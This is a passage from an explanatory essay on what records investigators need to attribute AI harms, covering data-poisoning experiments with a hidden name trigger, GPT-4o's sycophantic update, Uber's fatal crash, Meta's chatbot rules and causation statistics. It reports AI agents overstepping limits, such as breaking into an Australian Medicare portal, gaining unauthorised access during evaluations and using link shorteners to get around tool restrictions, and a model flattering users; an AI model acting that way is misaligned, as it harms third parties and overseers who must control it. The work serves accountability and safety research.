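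Reading the training data seems an obvious way to find out what a model learned from it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how this can fail. They told one copy of a small language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the lists, so the data contained no German. Then they trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists and asked it ordinary questions:

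| Training data | German answers when the question mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 "Michael" lists | 0% |
| The same lists, with as many training steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| Twenty times as many "Michael" lists | At most 4% |
| 5,000 "Michael" lists and 100,000 ordinary lists for other users | 72% |

The ordinary lists came from the original model, which had no instruction to use German. Adding them made the hidden behaviour appear, but only when the question mentioned Michael. When the researchers removed the names from all the training data, the behaviour disappeared.

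Their explanation is that the "Michael" lists always combine two features, the name and the number task. A model trained on them alone links German with the task, so nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any trace of the German instruction, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple formula captures this:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

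L is the strength of the hidden behaviour, from 0 to 1, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely their tasks match. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link German with the task (a) and with the name (c). With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis. It doesn't explain why another model learned the German habit from a very large number of poisoned lists alone.

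The researchers found the same effect with harmful behaviour. They trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each under a system prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When four fifths of the training set was the model's own normal answers, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary prompt it was only 4.5 per cent, so a routine safety test would probably have missed the problem.

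An auditor who may read the data but not retrain the model could study all 105,000 lists and see only names and numbers. An auditor allowed to train only on the suspicious part could also be misled, because the resulting model would not produce German and the auditor might clear the data that was responsible. The right experiment is to remove the suspicious part from the full training set and retrain. The German would then disappear. It would also disappear if the clean lists were removed instead, so both sets are but-for causes, although only the "Michael" lists carried the German habit.

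Without retraining the model, the auditor can still ask how the developer produced each part of the data. Those records would include the instruction to answer in German, which is missing from the lists. The auditor can also look for features that mark one source, such as a name or a template, and question the finished model with and without them. Thinking to test the name Michael is harder than detecting its effect. If each question mentioning Michael had an independent 72 per cent chance of a German answer, the chance of getting no German answers to five such questions would be less than 1 in 500.

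These experiments used small models and data the researchers built for the purpose, and they did not cover pretraining. Nobody yet knows how often this happens in commercial training, but an auditor can't certify a dataset as harmless just by reading it or by testing one part in isolation.

### When a deployment fault is enough

The electrician's investigator does not need build records. If the bank corrects the old policy and the mistaken default, and the same model then approves the application every time, those faults explain the refusal. Almost any competent model would have recommended refusal after reading the same policy and credit record. Likewise, nobody needed Claude's training data to explain the stray Thai characters in its August 2025 responses, because a wrong server setting caused them.

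Even if the harm stops once the deployment fault is fixed, the model's training may have contributed, because a better-trained model might have handled the fault. Investigators can test this by giving the same faulty input to other models. If those models also fail, the training data can probably wait. If they don't, investigators still need the developer's training records. The programmer Ian Bicking, for example, suspected that the changes made to Grok's prompt in July 2025 would not have made other models fail.

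## Test results and warnings: what the developer knew

A developer can build a fault into a model without knowing that it is there. Build records explain how the fault arose, but to find out what the developer knew, an investigator needs its test results and the warnings it later received. Four histories can lead to the same harm:

- The developer tested for the fault, found it and released the system anyway.
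- The developer tested for the fault and missed it.
- The developer never tested for the fault.
- Somebody reported the fault after release, and the developer did not act.

A developer can receive warnings after release no matter how it tested the system, so the investigator has to ask separately what the developer knew before release and what it learned afterward.

| Histories to tell apart | Records that separate them |
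|---|---|
| Found or missed | The result of each test case, and the pass mark |
| Found or never tested | A list of every test the developer ran, with results, including unpublished ones |
| Missed or never tested | The test cases, the number that could have triggered the fault, and the snapshot tested |
| Ignored after release, or any of the others | Complaints and monitoring alerts, with dates and a note of what staff did about each |

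Red-team reports describe deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. They count as test results if they date from before the release and as warnings if they date from after it.

A complaint in the files is weak evidence of knowledge if nobody understood it. Anthropic, for example, did not at first connect the complaints of August 29, 2025 with that day's routing change. The investigator also needs to know who opened a complaint, what they thought it meant and what they did next. The same goes for automatic alerts. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI documented the themes of his conversations, but even if it did, it may be that no employee read the record.

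### Why a published score seldom settles the matter

Suppose the developer of the bank's loan assistant announces that it handled 99 per cent of 1,000 test applications correctly. Suppose also that when an applicant has a namesake in the credit bureau's files, the assistant confuses the two people one time in five. The announcement would be true of all three of these tests:

| Applicants with namesakes | Errors among them | Other errors | Score | History |
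|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 99% | Found |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 99% | Missed |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 99% | Never tested |

If the system makes errors on 20 per cent of such applicants, a test that includes only five of them has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8^5) of showing no errors. If the pass mark was 95 per cent, a developer could truthfully announce a pass despite having ten recorded examples of the fault. Developers usually keep their test prompts private, so an outsider can't tell which row of the results is relevant.

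A test score also applies only to the version tested. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch there. OpenAI described its safety testing in public reports called system cards, but only for big new launches. A score from GPT-4o's launch is therefore poor evidence about the model people were using a year later.

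The tested system may also lack the product's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), models in cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards that released models have. A failure in such a test therefore does not prove that the public product would have failed.

Even when tests on the right version find no failures, they don't rule out rare ones. As with replays, 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000.

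Some safety tests cannot block a release. In spring 2025, the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress. A developer could therefore find a fault through testing without any rule requiring a response. An investigator should ask what counted as failing a test and what happened when a model failed.

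### A search that covered less than it seemed to

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, relying on an AI agent for the search so that it could publish quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found another set in which Claude had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident.

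The scan did not cover the fourth incident because the search had left out the whole set of transcripts containing it. Without a list of the files scanned, it would look to an outsider as if the scan had examined the incident and missed it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is much stronger evidence than the earlier scan, though Claude did not review any transcripts that the filter didn't flag.

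### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

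The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- **Offline evaluations**, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
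- **An A/B test**, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that they liked it.
- **Expert testers** inside the company spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

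Although a few testers were uneasy about the update, OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The trial was poor evidence on sycophancy. Many people enjoy flattery and give it a thumbs-up, so the ratings could have looked good whether the new version was more helpful or only more flattering. OpenAI had also just added such ratings to the training, so the trial partly measured whether that training had made the model better at winning approval.

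How much the company knew depends on what the testers wrote. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but some of its testers had noticed something, which the company later summarized as "slightly off". One tester might have had a vague doubt, or several might have described flattery without using the word. To find out, an investigator would want the original notes, with their dates and the number of testers who agreed.

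OpenAI could not say for certain what had caused the behaviour. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account later that week, it blamed a combination of changes, but called this an "early assessment". It said user feedback had probably amplified the sycophancy. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

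To settle the question, OpenAI could have retrained the model with different combinations of the changes, but neither account reports such an experiment.

### What outsiders could have found out about GPT-4o

The behaviour was easy to find. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes users noticing that the model agreed with them even when it should have disagreed. An outsider could have confirmed the fault by sending the model a hundred terrible business plans and counting how often it praised them. Repeating the test after the rollback would have shown that the earlier version was better.

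Finding the cause was harder. According to MacStories, the AI writers Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick had collected examples and a system prompt change that might have caused them. In its account, OpenAI mentions changing the system prompt only as the repair it made on Sunday night. If that was the change outsiders had spotted, they had mistaken the repair for the cause. A timestamped change log would have prevented the confusion.

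OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Outsiders had no way to discover the new reward, the missing test, the result of the user trial or the testers' doubts until the company chose to publish a second account. Willison (2025), who had criticised the first account as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

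He was right that it was far better, but it still has no scores, sample sizes, test questions or testers' notes. Readers have to take OpenAI's word that the evaluations looked good, and can't check whether they contained anything that might have revealed the problem. The company did promise to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and to publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

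### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The people affected by GPT-4o's behaviour could at least see it. People who don't know that anything has happened can't ask for a log or preserve their own evidence, so a delay in telling them also leaves them without information.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation, so no customer was involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute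 of Health and Welfare. Then it found a way into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
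| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The rest of the delay was within the Australian government, but OpenAI contributed to it by writing to a mailbox for security tips from the public.

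OpenAI presumably had a log of the agent's actions from the first day, but that doesn't mean anyone there knew what was in it. The company found the breach in a review of past activity that it began after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the attack became public in July. To find out whether OpenAI could have known sooner, an investigator would need any monitoring alerts from June. If there were none, the monitoring missed the breach or did not cover that run. If there were any, somebody may have failed to act on them.

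OpenAI said in its email that a model had run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered to supply supporting evidence. To verify this account, the agency would need the model's full activity log and its own server's records for June 19, if it still had them.

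The public account of the other websites changed. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's contact with three other sites as "entirely normal". The tabled documents later showed that the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of them, the institute. On September 28 OpenAI apologised and identified four agencies, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). By October 6 OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

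Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

His concession is more convincing than the original reason. A vague or mistaken warning can waste an agency's time, and OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations around the world. That workload helps explain why OpenAI took so long to find the breach, but not why it waited another month after documenting it. Services Australia had server records that OpenAI did not, and could have started checking them in August. The flaw was still there on September 15, so anyone else who found it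 during that month could have used it.

Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In November his government published the 18 recommendations of its own review but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested the reason was national security.

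### The false tip in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia police waited 81 days, almost as long as the Australian government, to hear about Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip. Anderson reports that the model had filled out a form indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This probably limited the harm, but it also made the police less likely to investigate where the tip had come from. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

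Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published a wider account of its models' unintended actions, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts the actions into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the impact of the known cases to be minimal. It notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

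The company did not name the organisations in its examples, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have, because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and the organisations had asked not to be named. Security is a good reason to withhold details about a server with a flaw that others could exploit. It is a weaker reason for an ordinary web form, because the form worked as intended and the model should not have submitted it.

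Anderson describes another case from the account, in which a model submitted forms to an undisclosed government website when it should have stopped first. The agency knows, but if one of the forms named a real person, that person would have to rely on the agency to tell them.

To judge the delay in Philadelphia, an investigator would need to know when Anthropic's staff first noticed the tip. If they noticed it on October 6, the company was slow to detect it but quick to report it. If they noticed it in August, the company waited weeks to tell the police.

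## Purpose and decisions: why the system was designed and released as it was

Test results and complaints can establish that a company knew about a weakness, but they seldom explain why it was still there when the harm occurred. To find out, an investigator needs ideation and decision records. Ideation records date from when people were working out what to build, and cover the intended use and users, the alternatives people rejected and how they planned to measure success. Decision records cover the risks people later accepted, the objections they heard, the approval to launch, and the contracts that divide duties between developer and deployer. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) notes that rigorous inquiries could require access to "governance controls and design decisions", and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors see governance records.

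In the electrician's case, the records might contain the following:

| Record | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Intended use and users | A plan for the system to advise loan officers, who would make the decisions |
| Alternatives rejected | A proposal to match credit records by date of birth as well as name |
| Measures of success | A target of five minutes per application |
| Risks accepted, and by whom | A manager's agreement to leave old policies in the retrieval store until August |
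| Staff objections | An officer's email warning that nobody has time to read every refusal |
| Launch approval | The names of those who approved the launch, and their conditions |
| Contract | A clause making the bank responsible for keeping its policies up to date |

The activity log, unlike any of these, can show how the system produced her refusal on June 10. But it can't explain why the old policy was still in the store months after the bank had dropped it. Everyone may have forgotten it, or a manager may have known about it and put off removing it to meet a launch date. The log would be the same in either case, even though the manager's responsibility would be very different.

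The contract matters because it may show which company was responsible for each of the two faults in the refusal. It might make the bank responsible for the policies and the developer responsible for matching credit records. If it doesn't cover matching, each company may have assumed that the other was checking.

### Tracing an accident back to an organisation

Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation scheme that sorts the causes of an accident into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made those acts more likely, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. An investigator who considers only unsafe acts will usually blame whoever was closest to the harm.

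At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The system was in control, and a test driver employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, spent 20 months on its inquiry. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the data that the driving system recorded:

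| Seconds before impact | What the system recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane |
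| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | The system plans a gradual slowdown and sounds an alarm |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The log shows that the system detected the woman and had been tracking her for more than five seconds. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road.

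### The design decisions behind the log

To explain the behaviour in the log, the Board needed descriptions of the software's design and Uber's reasons for it. The design made no allowance for jaywalking. The software also suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the Board it had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow gradually, even though braking harder could have made the impact less severe.

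The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for the brakes. To judge the original decision, an investigator would want to know whether anyone had suggested these changes earlier and why Uber hadn't made them.

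### Who was watching the road

Video from a camera inside the car showed that the operator had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. She told investigators that she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity, and streaming records showed that her account was playing a television programme. The Board calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

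Her supervisors could have watched similar video from earlier shifts, but they rarely checked any operator's recordings, and the Board found no evidence that they had checked hers. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The Board cited research on automation complacency, which finds that people become worse at monitoring a system when it seldom fails.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in the passenger seat of each car to take notes on the system's behaviour. Uber said a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. But the second employee could also have spotted a hazard and reminded the operator of her duties.

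The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes the organisation behind these choices. Uber's self-driving group had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had a list of company values for guidance, starting with "We do the right thing. Period." The head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, but no experience in safety management.

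The choices about braking and staffing each had a plausible reason, but together they left a single operator as almost the only protection against a collision. A proper safety plan would have made somebody responsible for considering their combined effect.

### What the Board concluded

The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. According to ISHN, a safety magazine, the Board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

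Green, a critic of the report, argues that the terms "probable cause" and "contributing factor" obscure the explanation and imply blame. The but-for test supports part of this criticism. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. If Volvo's simulation is right, its braking system probably would have too. In Uber's simulation, a later version of its software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. The operator's distraction and Uber's design choices can therefore all be but-for causes, and the Board's labels don't show that one made more difference than another.

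### A warning sent days earlier

An Uber manager also objected in writing. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving group, sent an 890-word email to its head, other executives and lawyers days before the crash, warning that the cars were "routinely in accidents". *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (Leftlane News, 2018) reports that he also criticised the drivers' behaviour and proposed putting a second person back in each car.

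The email is strong evidence that someone inside Uber had recognised the danger and suggested a remedy. But the executives had only days to act on it and may not have read it, so earlier warnings would be stronger evidence that they could have prevented this crash.

Miller's figures also need checking. Leftlane News quotes him as describing accidents "nearly every other day". According to the NTSB, Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, or about one a fortnight. Miller may have included accidents during manual driving or cases of minor damage, or he may have been describing a particularly bad period. The individual incident reports could explain the difference.

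### Meta's rules for chatbots

Outsiders learned about Meta's internal rules for its chatbots from a leaked document in August 2025. Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) reported that the rules, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Horwitz, the reporter, found that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist.

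The document gave reason to think that staff had classified a chatbot's flirting with a child as acceptable. Someone who saw only the chatbot's replies might have assumed that a filter had failed. Willison (2025) wrote in *15th August 2025* that documents like this are some of the best evidence of how such systems can be expected to behave.

Meta's rules don't prove that any particular conversation took place. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that they set out what was acceptable, which was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". To connect the rules with a child's experience, an investigator would need the chat log and evidence that Meta had applied the rules to the model the child used.

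Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the company called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said its policies prohibited content that sexualised children. It did not comment on a separate rule that allowed statements demeaning people because of their race.

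Meta's explanation could be true despite the approvals, since someone can approve a 200-page document without reading every example. The drafts and reviewers' comments would be much better evidence. If they showed that a manager kept the passage after a reviewer objected to it, Meta could hardly call it a mistake.

In a letter to Meta published by his office, Senator Edward J. Markey treated the delay in revising the rules as evidence that the company disregarded child safety. He had already written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about its chatbots in September 2023.

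ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to introduce new protections for children in August 2026. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* puts the cost at $567 million, on top of the $375 million imposed by a jury that found Meta had hidden the full scope of its apps' harm to mental health. The case concerned social media, so it doesn't establish whether the chatbot rules harmed anyone, but the jury's finding shows how much can depend on evidence of what a company knew.

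### The argument for decision records

The case for giving investigators these records has four steps:

1. Responsibility for a harm depends partly on what people could have foreseen and what they could have done differently.
2. In a company, the person who knows about a risk may not be the person with the authority to act on it.
3. The same faulty system can result whether staff overlooked a weakness, accepted it, or hid it from the person who approved the launch. Its weights and activity logs would be the same in each case.
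4. An investigator therefore needs evidence of who knew, who decided and why.

The first step doesn't always apply, because some laws make a company liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless. Under those laws, an injured person may be able to win compensation without any records of the company's decisions.

The fourth step also allows for testimony. Uber itself told the Board why it had removed the second employee. But people forget, and they have reasons to defend themselves. The operator's account of using the tablet would have been hard to challenge without the tablet's data. The argument is therefore strongest when an investigator must divide responsibility between people or companies whose accounts differ.

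### Whether hindsight is unfair

A reasonable trade-off can look reckless after someone has died. Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier incidents, another vehicle had rear-ended a test car, though the Board's figures don't show how many of these collisions followed sudden braking. The Board accepted that briefly suppressing braking could be reasonable from a technical perspective.

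Dated records are the best protection against this kind of unfairness, because they show what people knew at the time. They don't help Uber much on jaywalking, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met jaywalkers, and it trained operators to expect them. But even the Board's vice chairman, who called the crash "predictable and avoidable", used the words "In hindsight" when judging the Volvo's brakes superior.

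An investigator can also ask what other risks the same managers accepted, including those that never led to harm. One bad outcome is weaker evidence of recklessness if the managers usually tested alternatives and added safeguards than if they approved everything without discussion.

### Whether disclosure stops people writing things down

Employees may avoid writing down doubts if they expect a hostile lawyer to read them. This objection is serious because the most useful records are often the most embarrassing. A manager who would once have sent an email like Miller's might phone instead. Investigators would then have less evidence, and executives could more easily forget the warning.

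But companies can't run large projects from memory, and Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees in five locations. Keeping few records didn't protect the group from criticism either, since the Board treated the missing safety plan as evidence of a poor safety culture.

Regulators could require a short record of each important decision, with the reason, the main objection and the name of the person who accepted the risk. They could exempt brainstorming and early drafts, where people most need freedom to be wrong. Some staff would still write bland entries, but investigators could compare those entries with test results and complaints from the same week.

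Limiting how others can use the evidence may also help. US law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. This makes it safer for a company to cooperate, but an injured person's lawyers have to prove the same facts with other evidence. Legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers, raises a similar conflict.

### A decision that nobody recorded

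Uber said managers sometimes checked videos of operators, but they kept a record only when they found a violation. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber couldn't supply documents showing whether or when it had checked for phone use. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Nobody can tell how serious a problem the managers were ignoring without knowing how many operators they checked. Phone use was rampant if they checked 20, but fairly unusual if they checked several hundred.

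The missing allowance for jaywalkers is harder to trace to a decision. The Board's report explains what the software lacked but doesn't identify anyone who chose to leave it out. An engineer might have proposed the feature and a manager postponed it, or the designers might never have discussed it. If they never discussed it, even complete company records would show no decision, because nobody made one.

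Other evidence can fill part of the gap. The training material shows that some people at Uber expected jaywalkers, though the software's designers may not have written or read it. Old task lists and code changes might show whether anyone had started work on the feature, and interviews could establish whether the designers had talked about it. If these turn up nothing, the investigator can still ask whose job it was to compare the hazards in the training course with the limits of the software. At Uber, the head of operations was responsible for assessing such risks.

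## Data about other people: finding harms that no single case reveals

The electrician's file holds only one decision, so it can't show whether the bank's system treats women worse than men or how often the system makes mistakes. A mix-up between people with the same name might happen to one applicant in fifty or one in a million. Similarly, one smoker's medical notes could never have proved that smoking causes lung cancer, because people who have never smoked get it too.

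To find such harms, an investigator needs to know how many people the system dealt with, what happened to them and which groups they belonged to. The investigator also needs a comparison group of similar people who did not use the system, or who differ only in their sex, race or age. Different organisations usually hold these data:

| Data | A bank's loan system | A chatbot and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
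| Everyone exposed | The bank's list of applicants | The developer's records of who used the chatbot |
| Outcomes | The bank's decisions, and repayments on the loans it made | Records kept by hospitals and coroners |
| Group membership | The bank's application forms, if they asked | Medical records of age and earlier illness |
| Comparison group | Men with the same incomes and debts | Health surveys of similar people who don't use chatbots |

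Some of the data may not exist. The bank knows which borrowers failed to repay, but it can't count its mistaken refusals because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Records also lack group membership when nobody asked for it. The 2019 study of the health-care algorithm was possible because the researchers knew each patient's race, which the algorithm did not use.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, and that developers and deployers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects. They cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. But people can report only what they notice, such as a service that has stopped working, and they can't feel their own risk of an illness rise by half.

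### General and specific causation

General causation means that something can cause a certain kind of harm, while specific causation means that it caused that harm to a particular person. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains to American judges that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, focuses on general causation.

When a harm has few other explanations, an investigator can often prove specific causation without population data. For example, if an agent's log contains the command that disabled a computer, the investigator doesn't need data on other computers. Population data matter most for harms that also happen without AI, such as a refused loan or a suicide.

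A formula connects the two kinds of causation:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

RR, the risk ratio, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 unexposed people develop an illness:

| RR | Cases per 1,000 exposed people | Extra cases | Probability that the exposure caused a given case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 10 | 10 ÷ 30, or one third |
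| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 ÷ 40, or one half |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 40 ÷ 60, or two thirds |

In the earlier example, the bank's system approved 62 per cent of men and 51 per cent of women with the same incomes and debts. It therefore refused 38 per cent of the men and 49 per cent of the women, which makes RR about 1.29. By the formula, the probability that a refused woman would have got her loan if she had been a man is 11 ÷ 49, or about 22 per cent.

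Civil courts generally ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm, so a relative risk (RR) of 2 has become an important threshold. Schachtman Law (2011), a defence lawyer's blog, quotes a 1982 decision about a nerve disorder that followed swine flu vaccination. The court held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, there was more than a 50 per cent chance that it had caused a given case of the disorder.

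### Why the formula can be wrong

The formula assumes that the two groups would have had the same risk without the exposure. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) calls this assumption reasonable for randomised studies but weak for observational data. If people who are already unwell are more likely to be exposed, RR will be too high and the formula will overestimate the probability of causation.

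It also assumes that the exposure never prevents the harm. In both columns below, RR is 1.5:

| Among 1,000 exposed people | Exposure prevents no cases | Exposure prevents some cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the exposure | 20 | 20 |
| Cases it prevents | 0 | 15 |
| Cases it causes | 10 | 25 |
| Cases that occur | 30 | 30 |
| Share of those cases that it caused | 33% | 83% |

The statisticians James Robins and Sander Greenland warned about this kind of error in 1989. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) explains their point that an RR below 2 doesn't mean the probability of causation is below 50 per cent. Even when the groups are comparable, the formula gives only a minimum. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) gives an example in which a woman's risk is 30 per cent with an exposure and 12 per cent without it. The formula gives 60 per cent, but the data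 are compatible with anything from 60 to 100 per cent.

Counting cases can also miss harm when an exposure makes an illness start sooner. If someone falls ill in April because of an exposure, but would otherwise have fallen ill in November, a study that counts cases over the whole year will find no extra case.

The average may also be wrong for a particular person. Suppose an exposure multiplies the risk by five for one person in eight and has no effect on the rest. If everyone started with the same risk, RR for the whole group would be 1.5 and the formula would give one third. The right figure is 80 per cent for the vulnerable people and zero for the others.

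Schachtman Law replies that such objections may be true, but that the claimant has the burden of proof and researchers can study the relevant subgroup. That is a fair answer to a claimant whose only evidence is a relative risk of 1.5. It doesn't help a defendant who presents the same figure as proof that its product probably wasn't the cause.

### Signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations

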